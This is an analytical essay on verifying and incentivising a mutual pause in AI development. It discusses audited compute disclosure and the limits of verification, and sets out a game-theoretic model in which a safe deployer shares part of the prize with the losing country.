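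For ongoing checks, Larsen and Dean suggest that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for research into new capabilities and 19 percent to serve customers. The proposal partly answers R Street, since computing power can serve as a rough equivalent of tonnage, though it doesn't measure how capable the resulting models are.

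Inspection may push the parties towards a stricter deal than they want. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) compares two kinds of check. One would confirm that computers are running only approved models, which would support a complete pause in training. The other would confirm that training stays within agreed limits, which would allow some progress but is arguably harder to do. A cautious party that offers a mild slowdown may therefore find that only a complete pause is easy to verify.

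The condition "we slow if you slow" favors the leader. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive called for pacing. If everyone slows by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead, so a follower may see the offer as a bid for a larger share and ask for something in return.

Voters may not notice that a proposed pause is conditional. In Astral Codex Ten's imaginary dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a pause keeps explaining that China would pause too, and an opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead. A politician who expects that reaction may prefer to say nothing about slowing down.

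### Sharing the prize

Tan doubts that a voluntary pause can work, because it leaves the rewards of winning unchanged. Inspection helps while both countries are far from a usable system, since each can see that it has time. But if one country is about to deploy, inspection also reveals this to the country that is behind, which may then rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan's remedy is to promise the loser part of the prize.

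In the version of the model described earlier, the loser got nothing. Suppose instead that whoever deploys a safe system must give the other country a fraction S of its value. With π the chance that the system is safe, D the loss from a catastrophe and I the cost of deployment, Tan finds that the race stops being premature once S reaches

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

At this share, a country gains from going first only if the prize is large enough to justify the danger to both countries. The table again uses a 90 percent chance of safety and a deployment cost of 9.

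| Loss from a catastrophe (D) | Loser's share needed (S*) | Smallest prize worth going first for, without sharing | Smallest prize worth going first for, with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 40% | 10 | 50 |
| 360 | 44.4% | 10 | 90 |
| 720 | 47.1% | 10 | 170 |

Without sharing, each country rushed when the prize was 40 and D was 360. If the loser receives 44.4 percent, going first is worth −25 and going second is worth −20. Neither country now wants to go first, and both get zero if they wait.

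Sharing also settles the division before anyone knows who will win, so a country can say openly that it fears a catastrophe without losing any of its share. The countries might still argue about D, since the formula gives the loser more when the danger is greater. But quadrupling D raises the required share only from 40 to 47 percent, and an even split is enough at any D. Tan recommends sharing more than the formula requires because extinction, unlike a delay in benefits, is irreversible.

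The promise is hard to enforce, because a country that had just acquired the most powerful technology in the world might refuse to pay, and no court could force it to. Money also can't replace everything the loser stands to lose. If a government fears its rival's military dominance, 44 percent of the economic gains may not be enough to make it wait.

Even a guaranteed equal share does not stop a country from racing if it thinks its rival is careless. Suppose it gives its own system a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 87 percent. With a prize of 40, a D of 360 and equal sharing, deploying first is worth −27 to it and letting its rival deploy first is worth −29.4, so it would still rush to deploy first.
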